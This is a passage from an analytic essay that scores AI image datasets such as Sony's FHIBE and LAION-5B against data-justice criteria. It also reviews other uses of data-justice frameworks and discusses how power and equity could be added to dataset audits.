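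Sony required its vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, so even if all of that had gone to the people photographed, they would have received about $156 each on average. Hutiri and Hoag don't give the actual rates, though vendors had to report them to Sony. The named creators all worked at Sony AI, and the documents describe no research role for anyone who supplied pictures. A score of 2 seems fair because the data are free and Sony set a minimum for pay, but a stricter auditor could give a 1.

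**Identity** concerns who appears in the dataset and who chose their labels. People reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and could decline to answer some questions. Xiang told AIhub that Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender identity or sex because people more often disclose pronouns publicly. Quality checkers couldn't change these answers, but they could overrule what people said about their "apparent" skin tone, hair and eye colour. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*, the project's home page, describes the attributes as "not guessed", which is too strong for the apparent ones.

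One list in the datasheet includes gender identity and biological sex among the things people reported, although Xiang says Sony didn't collect them. The list may be left over from an earlier plan, but an auditor should check, because anyone who gave that information would want to know where it is.

Sony aimed for an even spread over 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with more young people and more people of African and Asian ancestry than it had planned, and fewer older people. In Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), the researcher Julienne LaChance describes vendors who met diversity targets within categories "but not across them". They supplied varied skin tones, but the only people swimming or doing yoga were white. The team responded by defining 1,234 intersectional groups. Unless those groups overlap heavily, they average fewer than two people each, which is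 too few to measure separate error rates.

Sony excluded children, anyone who failed a short English test, and residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and the US states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Illinois, Texas and Washington may have been excluded because they have laws on biometric data, which would mean Sony left out some of the people with the strongest legal rights over images of their faces. The quotas for annotators had only two pronoun groups, and someone who chose neither counted as half of each. FHIBE gets a 2 because people chose the most sensitive labels themselves, but the documents describe no way to correct a label after release.

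**Participation.** Could the people affected shape the dataset, or refuse? Invitations had to state the purpose, the pay range and risks such as deepfakes. Hutiri and Hoag describe no stage at which the people photographed could change the purpose or the terms. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony undertakes to act on requests within 30 days, replace the images and email users to ask them to delete the old version, though it can't undo software that others have already built. The right to withdraw gives contributors real power, but only as individuals. Sony AI calls them "partners", but the score is 1 because, on the scale from supplying data to owning it, they supplied data.

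An auditor would also want to know how many people have withdrawn, and whether Sony consulted anyone before moving the dataset to Mozilla. The datasheet lists the project's website as one way to withdraw, but Sony AI now provides that site only for marketing, archival and informational purposes. A test request would show whether people can still withdraw that way.

**Knowledge.** This criterion concerns whose understanding decides what is correct. Many of the labels are outlines of faces and bodies, where standpoint hardly matters and agreement was around 90%. Skin tone, hairstyle and activity leave more room for judgement, and agreement between vendors on these was 70%. Sony generally accepted values above 0.75 for such labels, so this fell short if the two figures use the same measure. Hutiri and Hoag concede that these labels are noisier. They report correcting patterns of disagreement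 as they went, but answer "Not assessed" when asked how individual responses relate to the final labels. A user therefore can't tell whether a correction fixed a mistake or overrode a reasonable view. People's own answers about their pronouns and ancestry were final, but only within categories that Sony chose. The dataset scores 1 on this criterion, and arguably 2.

### LAION-5B

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for images with alt-text, the description that a page supplies for people who can't see the picture. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, to discard the worst matches, about 90% of 50 billion images. The dataset contains links to the images, not copies.

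LAION-5B scores 1 on access. It gave outside researchers material that only a few companies had held before, but training on it takes a supercomputer, and LAION arranged no benefit for the people pictured. It scores 0 on participation because nobody asked the people pictured. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) argues that a public profile setting is far from clear consent to years in a published dataset, and that a copyright licence is separate from consent. This answers the usual defence that people who post pictures publicly mean to share them.

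It also scores 0 on identity, this time on independent evidence. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) audited an earlier subset of about 400 million pairs. It used software to find nearly 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to label, and trained classifiers to guess their perceived gender and race. The classifiers labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women. In pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people perceived as men was 57% higher than usual, the share perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as large as usual.

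The racial labels are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier (0.654 against 0.638 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). More than half of the people had no visible cue that the classifier could use. But labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain gaps as wide as the Middle Eastern one. Girrbach and colleagues mark the labels as perceived and release them only on request, which meets the identity criterion for labels that have to be guessed.

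The dataset scores 1 on knowledge. Whoever wrote the web page supplied the description, and CLIP's score determined whether it was kept. But Schuhmann and colleagues published the score for each surviving pair, and they tagged most offensive material instead of deleting it so that users could judge for themselves. They also acknowledge that cultures differ about what is harmful.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) says it withdrew the dataset the same day, compared it with lists from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links, which it calls an upper bound on links to material known to its partners. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports that the Stanford team had found more than 3,000 suspected instances. LAION also removed links that Human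 Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version of 5.5 billion pairs, which users can get only after stating their affiliation and agreeing to research use. These changes improved the dataset but don't change its scores, because the people still in it had no say.

| Criterion | FHIBE | Main evidence | LAION-5B | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
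| Access | 2 | Makers' word, apart from the published terms | 1 | Makers' word, and outside researchers' use of the data |
| Identity | 2 | Makers' word | 0 | Independent audit of a subset |
| Participation | 1 | Makers' word | 0 | Makers' own account of the scraping |
| Knowledge | 1 | Makers' word | 1 | Makers' own account of the filtering |

Outsiders were able to make the most damaging findings about LAION-5B because its data were open. The most favorable findings about FHIBE rely on Sony's own account. An independent auditor could check that account by calling thirty participants, but only Sony and its vendors have the names, which they have good reason to keep private.

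### Training data and evaluation data

Comparing the two datasets directly is a little unfair, because one is training data and the other is evaluation data. The same criterion leads to different questions:

| Criterion | Training data | Evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can afford to train on the data, and who shares in what the models earn? | Can the people a product may fail run the test or see its results? |
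| Identity | Which groups appear with which words and activities? | Are there enough people in each group, correctly labelled, to detect a failure? |
| Participation | Could people keep their data out before training began? | Who chose which failures to test for, and which products may be tested? |
| Knowledge | Whose descriptions will the model learn to repeat? | Whose answers count as right? |

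Girrbach and colleagues provide some evidence that models pick up associations from their training data. For more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in matching LAION pictures with the gender leaning of models trained on LAION data. A linear fit explained roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' bias. They didn't retrain a model on rebalanced data, so this shows only a correlation, and their results on race were inconclusive. An evaluation set doesn't teach models such associations if developers respect a ban on training, but it can fail to reveal them if it includes too few people from a group.

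Withdrawal also works differently in the two datasets. Sony can replace a photograph in FHIBE, and the next test will run without it, but deleting a link from LAION-5B does not change a model already trained on the picture.

Scale is the strongest excuse for scraping. FHIBE's images cost about $30 each to collect, before quality checks and legal work, and at that price LAION-5B would have cost about $175 billion. The cost explains why nobody asked the people whose images were scraped, but it doesn't raise LAION-5B's participation score. Xiang hopes that developers will learn to train on smaller datasets, closer in size to those that can be collected ethically.

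### Adding up the scores

Now suppose an auditor has scored two invented datasets:

| Dataset | Access | Identity | Participation | Knowledge | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

The average prefers A and the lowest score prefers B.

Averaging lets a gain on one criterion make up for an equal loss on another. A is a point ahead on access, identity and knowledge and two points behind on participation, so it has the higher average. Easier downloads and better labels thus make up for not consulting anyone, but the researchers who benefit from the downloads may not be the people who should have been consulted. Weighting the criteria equally is also a choice, and B overtakes A if participation counts for more than one and a half times as much as each of the others.

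An average also assumes that the levels on the scale are equally spaced, which their definitions don't guarantee. An auditor who thinks that getting from 0 to 1 matters most might value the four levels at 0, 4, 5 and 6. The levels stay in the same order, but A now totals 17 and B 19.

If the lowest score decides the result, success on other criteria cannot make up for the worst failure. That is reasonable when the failure is grave, such as recording people against their will. But the rule gives A the same result as a dataset with 0 on everything, so A's makers get no credit for their labels. It also ranks a dataset with 1 on every criterion above A, although that dataset passes none of them and A passes three.

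Mittal and colleagues averaged their scores but also plotted how close each dataset was to a hypothetical one with perfect scores. The straight-line distance from a perfect 3, 3, 3, 3 is 3.16 for A and 2.65 for B, so B ranks higher. With this measure, high scores on some criteria can partly offset low scores on others, but one large shortfall is penalised more than several small ones of the same total.

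It is better to publish the four findings without a total. A total requires deciding how much each injustice counts against the others, and the auditor has no special authority to decide that. It also gives makers a reason to improve whatever is cheapest, and it can't include a finding of "cannot tell". A dataset could also score 3 on every criterion and still serve an unjust purpose, which no total would reveal.

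The objection to giving no total score is that a funder with one grant must choose between A and B, and will make up a total if the auditor doesn't provide one. That is true, but the funder then has to take responsibility for the trade-off. Sometimes there is no trade-off, as with FHIBE, which scores at least as high as LAION-5B on every criterion and so comes out ahead whatever the weights, though that doesn't make it a substitute for training data. Where the weights do matter, the people affected could set a minimum score in advance. If they ruled out funding any dataset that scores 0 on participation, for example, A would be excluded and its makers would know why.

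### Conflicts between the criteria

Improving one score can lower another, even when the makers act in good faith.

**Open access and community control.** LAION argues that open datasets are safer because outsiders can find problems in them, as they did with LAION-5B. Thiel, by contrast, argues in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) that such a scrape "should have been confined to a research operation". LAION and Thiel are partly addressing different questions, because people can inspect data without being allowed to train on them or share them. A community could let an auditor listen to its recordings on the community's computers while refusing to give anyone a copy.

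FHIBE still shows a drawback of control. Its terms at release barred people from using it to evaluate law enforcement tools and some high-risk systems in work, education and immigration. This stops a police supplier from using the photographs to make face recognition more accurate, but also stops a campaign group from using them to prove that the police system fails on darker-skinned women. An auditor should check whether the licence on the new platform keeps the ban, and who could grant an exception. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) promotes new features that give "uploaders" more control over access and compensation. For FHIBE the uploader is presumably Sony, so the people photographed gain nothing directly from these features.

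For FHIBE, Sony collected data on disability, pregnancy, height, weight and country of residence, but publishes only totals. This protects people whose faces are public, though it also stops outsiders from measuring whether a model fails more often for disabled people. Pronouns involve a similar compromise. A trans woman who uses "she" is grouped with other women, so testers can't find failures specific to trans women. Sony could keep the private details and report only error rates, as a trusted organisation could with voice recordings. Until someone does that, the documentation should list the failures that FHIBE can't detect.

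**Plural labels and a single score.** Suppose 400 people describe their skin as dark, and checkers move 100 of them to another group. Model A misses 20 of the 400 faces, all among the remaining 300. Model B misses 22, of which 15 are among the 300. Model A has the lower error rate by people's own labels (5% against 5.5%), but Model B has the lower rate by the checkers' labels (5% against 6.7%). Publishing both figures would leave buyers without a simple ranking, but in this case, as in the insult benchmark, the ranking depends on which labels are used.

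A paid panel drawn by lot would be a reasonable compromise between consulting all 1,981 of FHIBE's subjects about every later decision and leaving every decision to Sony. The subjects already had to pass a language test, read a consent form, supply about six photographs each and fill in a long list of details. Consulting them all would burden them further, and many would probably ignore the emails, as most of Tattle's contributors preferred to leave licensing to others. A panel of twenty people working ten hours each at $25 an hour would cost $5,000, less than 1% of the roughly $758,500 that Sony spent on the dataset, excluding its own staff. The panel could have discussed the move to Mozilla, and anyone who preferred not to serve could have declined and kept the right to withdraw their pictures.

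## What happened when data justice was applied

People have applied data justice to government policy, maps of poor neighbourhoods, plans for rural data and the oversight of medical AI. No known audit of an AI dataset uses all six of the Turing team's pillars, or even just access, identity, participation and knowledge. The other attempts still give some idea of how well such a framework works, based on whether it separated better data practices from worse ones, whether two assessors would have agreed, and whether anything changed as a result.

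### The twelve partner organisations

Of these attempts, the Turing project consulted the most people. AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice* (2023) records more than 120 interviews and 12 workshops across five continents, and a report from each partner organisation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Policy Pilot Partners* lists four partners in Africa, three in the Americas and five in Asia and Oceania, including a women's technology network in Uganda and an open data enterprise in Shanghai.

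In the reports on Africa, Chile and Brazil, the partners mostly asked people what they thought of the pillars and whether they could use them. The partners did not use the pillars to evaluate a dataset.

CIPESA, which promotes the use of digital technology for development in East and Southern Africa, sent the African report to Leslie and colleagues in March 2022. It combined desk research, interviews and a workshop, and heard from 25 people, including regulators, lawyers, academics and disability campaigners. CIPESA counts 11 countries, but its list includes Uganda twice, so there are ten. The annex also lists CIPESA itself among the respondents' affiliations.

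In Chile, the partner was GobLab, a public innovation lab at Adolfo Ibáñez University. In *Final Report Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, Garrido, Cotoras and colleagues describe reviewing the draft guides, interviewing policymakers and developers, and holding a workshop, but they don't say how many people took part. At the workshop, policymakers assessed the power pillar and developers assessed equity, so the Chilean views on the other four pillars come from the interviews and the lab's own reading.

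In Brazil, ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, interviewed 11 people and held a two-hour online workshop for 32. It treated them all as policymakers, a term it defined broadly to include judges, campaigners and people from private companies. All 11 interviewees had unlimited internet access and six held advanced degrees, so they were describing exclusion that other people experienced.

People in the three places understood the same pillars differently:

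| Pillar | African countries | Chile | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Needs money and skills that governments lack | Open data, plain language, equipment | Transparency and an internet connection |
| Identity | Groups missing from official data | People whom systems include by force | Police facial recognition |
| Participation | Consultation for show | Consent, and better official channels | Design with users, who need education first |
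| Knowledge | Whether ordinary people can question experts | Cooperation between academic disciplines | Digital literacy and plain language |

African respondents thought that scarce resources made the access pillar "the least of policy makers urgent concerns". Chilean developers found it familiar because they associated it with open data, although Leslie and colleagues had argued that openness isn't enough. A Brazilian interviewee described how, during the pandemic, the government paid an emergency benefit through an app that required a taxpayer number, which some of the poorest people don't have. Others had no suitable phone or connection. The government later accepted applications by post, but according to the interviewee this lasted only a month.

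Views on identity differed the most. African respondents worried about people missing from the data. Kenya's last census had a category for intersex people, for example, but most countries in the region collect no such data. Chilean interviewees were more concerned about systems that include people against their will. Brazilian participants mostly discussed facial recognition, partly because police in the state of Ceará had a photograph of the American actor Michael B. Jordan in a database of suspects. Many at the workshop wanted a complete ban, while others would allow the technology in some contexts after an impact assessment.

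All three concerns fit Taylor's idea of visibility, but they could lead auditors to different verdicts on a speech dataset with few villagers in it.

CIPESA's respondents had encountered token participation. One described international organisations that design a survey on their own, then train local people to collect the data and present this as inclusion. Chilean developers thought participation could mean informed consent, or consumers sorting themselves into groups. The reports also conflict on affirmative action. African respondents listed it among practices that reinforce hierarchies, while some Brazilian interviewees complained that their country has too little of it.

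On knowledge, CIPESA's respondents disagreed about asking communities to scrutinise experts. Some considered it unrealistic because most people lack the skills. Others thought it would work if somebody explained the material properly, and one said developers should expect such feedback. People from affected communities doubted that strong objectivity would make much difference to them. They saw little in it that the slogan "nothing about us without us" didn't already cover.

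The interviewees distinguished good practices from bad ones. One praised CocôZap, a project in Rio de Janeiro in which residents of the Maré favelas report rubbish and sewage problems by WhatsApp, building a dataset to complement the official ones. But the interviewees already knew these examples, and they didn't need the pillars to see that an app is a bad way to pay benefits if it excludes the poorest people.

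The Chilean workshop gives the best evidence on whether two assessors would agree, and it suggests they might not. Participants warned that readers would interpret terms such as "social benefit" according to their own education. They disagreed about whether the guide's starting assumption, that society is already unbalanced, made it biased. One developer withdrew because they considered a case study of Venezuela's Homeland Card politically slanted.

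The partners asked for changes to the guides. CIPESA wanted simpler wording, versions in local languages and more attention to influence under the power pillar. Garrido and colleagues wrote that the draft "is not a guide", because it asked questions without recommending anything, and noted that developers value tools most. The final policymakers' version of *Data Justice in Practice* has a section on the partners' work but keeps the same six pillars, and the developers' version still has its long list of questions. None of the three reports records a ministry or company changing a data practice because of the pillars, but the partners wrote the reports during the project, so slower effects were unlikely to appear in them.

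### Maps of poor neighbourhoods

The most informative attempt used a different data justice framework and looked at real data. In 2019 Richard Heeks and Satyarupa Shekhar set out five dimensions of data justice and applied them to projects that had mapped poor communities in Nairobi in Kenya, Pune and Chennai in India, and Solo in Indonesia. The projects began between 2006 and 2010. City governments often had little or no usable data about such communities, and the organisers hoped that better maps would bring better services.

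- Procedural justice concerns how people handle the data. Only in Kibera, the Nairobi settlement, did residents collect the data themselves. In the other cities students or outside staff did it.
- Rights-based justice covers representation, privacy, access and ownership. The maps made communities visible, but some schools and pharmacies in Kibera didn't want to appear on them, and some settlements in Chennai refused to take part for fear of eviction.
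- Instrumental justice concerns results. In Chennai the data showed a need for 75 homeless shelters, and the city built 15.
- Structural justice concerns whether power in the wider society supports fair outcomes. Solo's mayor, Joko Widodo, made the maps an official part of the city's budgeting. In Pune, local politicians overturned a budget based on mapped needs.
- Distributive justice applies to the other four and concerns who gains most.

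Heeks and Shekhar conclude that the maps helped poor communities but probably widened the gap between them and everyone else. Aid organisations, officials and the groups that ran the projects had the skills and money to use the data, which most residents lacked. In Solo, public spending went disproportionately to the least poor areas. The conclusion about the gap is tentative because their evidence was qualitative and they had no way to measure the gap precisely.

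The framework was useful for separating better practices from worse ones because each project could do well on one dimension and badly on another. It also helped with interpreting missing data. When residents kept their settlement off the map to avoid eviction, Heeks and Shekhar recorded this as people asserting a right to privacy, though it would have shown up as a gap in a count of missing places.

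The evidence comes mainly from the organisers. Heeks and Shekhar interviewed nine senior people from the organisations behind the maps and also used project evaluations and independent studies. They interviewed no residents they had chosen themselves. Shekhar also worked for a group involved in the Chennai project, though the findings on Chennai are unflattering. No second team has scored the same projects, so it is unclear whether others would reach the same verdicts.

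The maps did change some things. An education official in Kibera had expected about 100 schools there, but the map showed more than 330. The data justice framework came about a decade after the projects began, and there is no record of a city or mapping group acting on its findings. *The Urban Data Justice Case Study Collection* adds ten studies from Latin America, Africa and Asia, but only some of them use data justice. The others use related critical approaches.

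### A proposal for rural data

Fendji (2025), in *From Community Network to Community Data*, proposes that villages collect and manage their own data. He had pointed out in the developers' guide that it is hard to involve every community in a country. Many rural places have no digital data, so he starts from community networks, which are internet connections that residents build and run themselves.

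His model combines a data pool, where many people put data into one shared store, with a data cooperative, whose members own the data together and have a say in how others use it. The network's existing board would bring in data experts and set the rules. Contributors might earn free internet vouchers, and pupils could gather data as schoolwork. Developers could then use the villagers' recordings to build speech recognition in their language.

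Fendji goes through each of the Turing team's pillars but changes the meaning of the knowledge pillar. He first defines it as literacy education that helps communities use data, whereas the Turing team meant respect for what communities already know. Later he merges it with the identity pillar and describes both as preserving heritage, languages and traditional practices, which is closer to the Turing team's meaning.

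The workshop in Brazil also shifted towards teaching people about technology. Digital literacy is worth having, but this reading of the pillar reverses who learns from whom. An auditor who followed it would look for training sessions, so the makers of the speech dataset could pass by running a computer course in the village while their transcribers kept "correcting" the coastal verb forms.

The plan also leaves a conflict between control and openness unresolved. Fendji wants communities to dictate how others use their data, but he also wants the shared store to follow open data principles, with free access. He doesn't explain how a village could stop outside companies from profiting most from an open store, which is the risk that Te Hiku Media's licences address. A pilot might show how villagers would settle this, but so far he has only recommended one.

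### Medicine and disability

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) use data justice in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* to decide what a hospital should do when evidence about some patients is weak. They coin the term "refined exclusion" for cases where a system looks successful on average, but its errors or uncertainties fall mainly on people the data cover poorly, and nobody in charge notices or acts.

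One example is an American algorithm that picked patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm rated Black patients as lower risk and fewer of them qualified.

Lee and colleagues divide Taylor's account of data justice into three parts: who the data represent, how people produced the data and made decisions, and what happens to patients. They set up a decision gate at each stage of a system's life, from defining its purpose to updating it. At each gate, the hospital specifies the minimum evidence, who reviews it and who has the authority to act. The hospital can go ahead, collect more data or test further, restrict the system's use, or pause or retire it.

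Lee and colleagues give the example of an invented hospital considering software to flag urgent chest X-rays. The hospital has only ten urgent cases from one group of patients, and the software misses one of them. The observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Lee and colleagues would have the committee record a gap in the evidence, and perhaps require a radiologist to check that group's images more closely. A finding of "cannot tell" would then have a practical consequence, which it wouldn't in an audit that only publishes its findings.

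The scheme also treats patients' accounts as evidence. A severe complaint, or several similar ones, triggers a formal review. This is close to the original meaning of the knowledge pillar.

The real cases that Lee and colleagues cite show that the problem exists, but not that the gates would catch it. Researchers found those failures by comparing groups of patients, without using data justice. Two reviewers at one hospital might agree fairly often, because they would share thresholds set in advance. Another hospital could set different thresholds, since Lee and colleagues think no single number suits every use. They acknowledge that the whole scheme still needs testing.

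Dalal, Teodoro and Rivas Velarde (2026), in *The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity*, reviewed research on AI for disabled people's health. They drew on theories of justice that overlap with data justice, including the capability approach and Nancy Fraser's ideas of redistribution, recognition and representation. Most of the systems they examined measure what a body can do. A rehabilitation algorithm, for example, may count walking again as success without considering whether the person has gone back to work. Software that extracts information from medical notes can find neglected details, but it has only clinicians' descriptions of patients to work from.

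The underlying data on disability are limited. Dalal and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,297 datasets from 133 low- and middle-income countries, fewer than a third of which included any question about disability.

Their questions for developers include whether disabled people help to collect, label and check the data, and whether they help to define success. These questions are nearly the same as the participation and knowledge criteria but come from other theories, which is some reason to think they aren't peculiar to the Turing team. But the review gives general verdicts, such as that a type of system "partially" reflects the capability approach, and doesn't score individual studies. The first author made the initial selection and wrote the first draft, and the others checked it. Another team could have picked different studies and reached harsher or kinder verdicts.

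### AI datasets

The attempts compare as follows:

| Attempt | What it examined | Better from worse? | Would two assessors agree? | Did anything change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three partner reports | Opinions of the pillars, and policy | Only through examples people already had | Probably not | Revised guides, same pillars |
| Heeks and Shekhar | Four mapping projects | Yes, by dimension | Untested | The maps had some effect, the framework none on record |
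| Fendji | A plan | Nothing yet to judge | Untested | No pilot yet |
| Lee and colleagues | Oversight of medical AI | Only in an invented case | Untested | No trial yet |
| Dalal and colleagues | Published research on AI and disability | In general terms | Untested | None reported |

The closest work on AI datasets uses other ideas of justice. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's five "faces" of oppression. They argue that the culture around AI benchmarks can involve four of them: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. They do not find the fifth, violence.

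Part of Branford and Kraft's evidence comes from an earlier study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which Kraft co-wrote. Several of the benchmarks had too many questions about men and Western places, and elite Western institutions had made most of the popular ones. Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or didn't define it at all. Both findings would matter to an auditor of identity or knowledge. But researchers obtained them by ordinary counting and reading, and Young's theory was used afterwards to explain why the results are unjust.

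Other recent work has different aims. In *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) propose data justice benchmarks for testing ways of governing AI. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes a tool that prompts developers to ask who designs a system and how power affects its data. Lafargue and colleagues audited face datasets, but for statistical balance rather than data justice.

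Separate studies have each done part of a proper test. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured agreement between raters, Sheppard and colleagues examined real speech datasets, and the researchers who followed Tattle recorded changes that contributors made. No known project has done all three for a single AI dataset, with or without the data justice pillars.

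## Power and equity, the two pillars left out

The four criteria leave out power and equity, which Leslie and colleagues list first. Critics can argue that a framework without them misses the worst injustices.

### What the power pillar covers

Leslie and colleagues list six levels at which power over data operates:

- Geopolitics: rich states and multinational companies influence which countries can develop their own data industries.
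- Economy and infrastructure: large technology companies decide who gets connected and who receives essential digital services.
- Law and standards: a few states, companies and trade associations have an outsized say in rules that everyone must follow.
- Organisations: governments and employers collect data from people who have no real way to refuse.
- Culture: ranking and recommendation software sorts people into separate publics.
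- Psychology: personalised services affect what people want and how they see themselves.

They also distinguish four forms of power, drawing on theorists such as Robert Dahl, Steven Lukes and Michel Foucault. Each could affect the speech dataset:

| Form | How it works | Example | What an auditor could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do | A fish-processing firm orders its staff to record their voices | Staff accounts, contracts |
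| Agenda-setting | A limits the options B can choose from | The village may pick either of two licences, and both allow the makers to sell the data | Early drafts, minutes |
| Ideological | B's beliefs lead B to accept or welcome a low position | Villagers think of their dialect as bad grammar and ask transcribers to correct it | Very little |
| Normalising | Experts and institutions set a standard by which people come to judge themselves | Schools adopt an app that marks pupils down for a coastal accent | The scoring rules, and a list of schools |

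The four criteria are hard to apply to the dialect example. The makers did what the villagers asked, so the dataset should do well on participation and knowledge. Leslie and colleagues would see the villagers as accepting a place in a hierarchy because it seems natural to them. But an auditor who fails the dataset for that reason claims to know the villagers' interests better than they do, which is close to the disrespect that the knowledge pillar is meant to prevent. The auditor could more safely report that the request followed decades of schooling in the standard language, and recommend that the makers also keep the uncorrected transcripts.

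### What the equity pillar covers

Leslie and colleagues think that better data only partly serve equity, because the decision to collect data can itself be unjust. They want developers to ask, before starting, whether a use of data would "enable or disable oppression". The questions in *Data Justice in Practice* include who took part in the decision to build a system, whether the problem needed AI at all, and whether affected communities could contest the plan.

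Audits usually start after a dataset exists, which is too late to prevent its collection. An auditor can still check whether anyone considered an alternative to collecting it. In the fishing village, a telephone line staffed by two local speakers might help the seventy-year-old more than a dictation app. The makers' minutes should show whether they compared the two. A record of the organisation dropping a project for this kind of reason would also be good evidence.

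Equity also rules out records that measure only "disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction, and difference", a list from research on Indigenous data. A government file on the village might have columns for debt, illness, unemployment and missed schooling. Even if every figure were correct, an official reading it would learn nothing about the boat cooperative or how many people speak two languages.

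As a remedy, Leslie and colleagues propose measurement justice, which means collecting data that draw on a community's strengths and serve goals it has set. For instance, a model could predict which kind of help keeps pupils in school instead of which pupils will drop out. They acknowledge that a fuller picture may require more data about people from whom too much is already collected. An auditor can at least show villagers the list of columns and ask what they would add or delete.

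### Can a dataset pass and still be unjust?

The case against using only four criteria goes like this:

1. A dataset audit judges the properties of a dataset and the way its makers produced it.
2. Some injustice depends on what people use a dataset for and who controls it.
3. Use and control can change while the dataset's properties and history stay the same.
4. So a dataset can pass all four criteria and still serve injustice.

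The premise about audits is too strong for these criteria. The participation questions cover who set the purpose and who can stop a release, so the auditor learns something about use and control. But the audit covers only what the makers planned and did up to a certain date, and it can't prevent the dataset from being used differently a year later. The premise about change seems to matter most, and it is plainly true.

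Suppose a country has a minority of 200,000 people. A bank lets customers open accounts by showing their faces to a phone, but its software rejects many faces from the minority. Researchers at a university in the minority's region photograph 4,000 people, half of them from the minority, so that they can measure errors equally well for both groups. The dataset does well on every criterion:

- Access: members of the minority can get the data free, and the bank trains and employs local engineers.
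- Identity: people chose their own labels and can change them.
- Participation: an elected committee helped set the purpose and shares control of the licence. One town declined to take part, and the researchers left it alone.
- Knowledge: annotators had marked headscarves as "face covered". Women on the committee objected, and the researchers changed the definition before labelling began.

A year later the interior ministry buys the improved software from the bank's supplier and installs it at railway stations in the minority's region. The ministry has a watch list of 1,000 people who taught in the minority's language after the government banned it from schools. The old software would have recognised 70% of them at a station and the new software recognises 98%, so if all of them pass through the stations, the police find 280 more teachers.

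The better software also makes fewer false matches. If the cameras scan 50,000 people a day and the rate of false matches falls from 1% to 0.1%, wrongful stops fall from 500 a day to 50. But the watch list itself is unjust, and the dataset has made the police better at enforcing it. A ministry spokesman could truthfully say that the system had become more accurate and that the gap between the two groups had closed, without addressing whether the list was just.

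If the ministry planned this from the beginning, an auditor could have caught it using the four criteria, because the researchers would have misled the committee about the purpose. If the idea came later, the auditor was right to pass the dataset at the time. The committee can now change the licence or delete the photographs, but the supplier has already trained its software. Another 198,000 members of the minority never supplied a photograph, so no consent form covers them. The argument holds for later uses of the dataset and for people who are not in it.

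States do use biometric systems in this way. Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all*, give the example of China's systems to track and control Uighurs in Xinjiang. In a country like that, the committee's agreement may also mean less, because its members could have feared the consequences of refusing. *The politics of data justice* (2025) notes that what data justice and participation mean under authoritarian rule has received little discussion. An auditor who could not interview committee members safely should answer "cannot tell" on participation.

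Blaming the ministry is a good defence of the researchers, who may have done everything right, but a weaker defence of the audit, because a funder reads an audit to decide whether to support similar work. Defenders of the dataset could compare the researchers to a knife-maker, who is not responsible for a stabbing, but this understates what the researchers could have foreseen. Nearly everyone has a use for a knife, while a dataset of faces from a minority is obviously useful to a government that already watches that minority.

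### Three ways to bring power and equity back

Before starting the audit, the auditor could ask what the data are for, who paid for them and who else would want them, and go no further if the answers are bad enough. These questions would make the audit only slightly harder to check, because grant applications, customer lists and licences already exist and two auditors can consult the same documents. In the face example, the question of who else would want the data matters most, because the stated purpose was harmless.

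The answers go out of date, however, so the report should state the use and the date it covers, and the auditor should check again after a sale or a new licence. For an open dataset, the answer may be "cannot tell". The auditor also needs a view on which purposes are unjust. Most people would agree about the watch list, but they might disagree about cameras that use the same software to look for missing children. Publishing a list of unacceptable purposes in advance, and letting affected people add to it, would make this judgement easier to challenge.

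An auditor could examine power within each criterion by asking who can cut off access, who benefits from the identity labels, who wrote the options that participants chose from, and who pays the annotators whose answers count. These questions rely on evidence the auditor is already collecting, and they would reveal cases where a committee only chose between two bad licences.

They would probably miss the railway cameras, because they cover the relationship between the makers and the community, which was good, and the harm came from a third party. Spreading power over four criteria also leaves readers without a single finding on it. Two auditors might file the same fact under different criteria, or assume that another criterion covers it.

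If an audit used all six pillars, the power criterion would require the auditor to judge the organisations around the dataset as well as the data. Company registers, procurement notices and lobbying records provide some evidence, but contracts between a supplier and a ministry may be secret, so the finding on power would often be "cannot tell". Auditors would probably also disagree more, as participants did at the Chilean workshop.

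Equity, as a sixth criterion, would work best at the funding stage, when a proposed dataset can still be refused. But someone would have to commission an audit of the proposal, and the people who want the dataset have little reason to pay for one.

The simplest sensible arrangement is to ask the purpose question first, judge the four criteria, and then publish separate written findings on power and equity, even if they only list what the auditor could not find out. A maker could still quote the four passes and leave out the rest, as in ordinary audit-washing, but readers of the full report would see what was omitted. This arrangement would have warned the researchers that the ministry was a likely customer, though it would not have stopped the ministry. The researchers might then have insisted that the bank's supplier sell the software only to banks.

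### Judging the institution that holds the data

The Tilburg researchers who developed much of the early theory have since moved from data to the institutions that govern them. Taylor and colleagues propose four benchmarks, in the sense of standards for judging a system of governance:

- It should preserve and strengthen public infrastructures and public goods.
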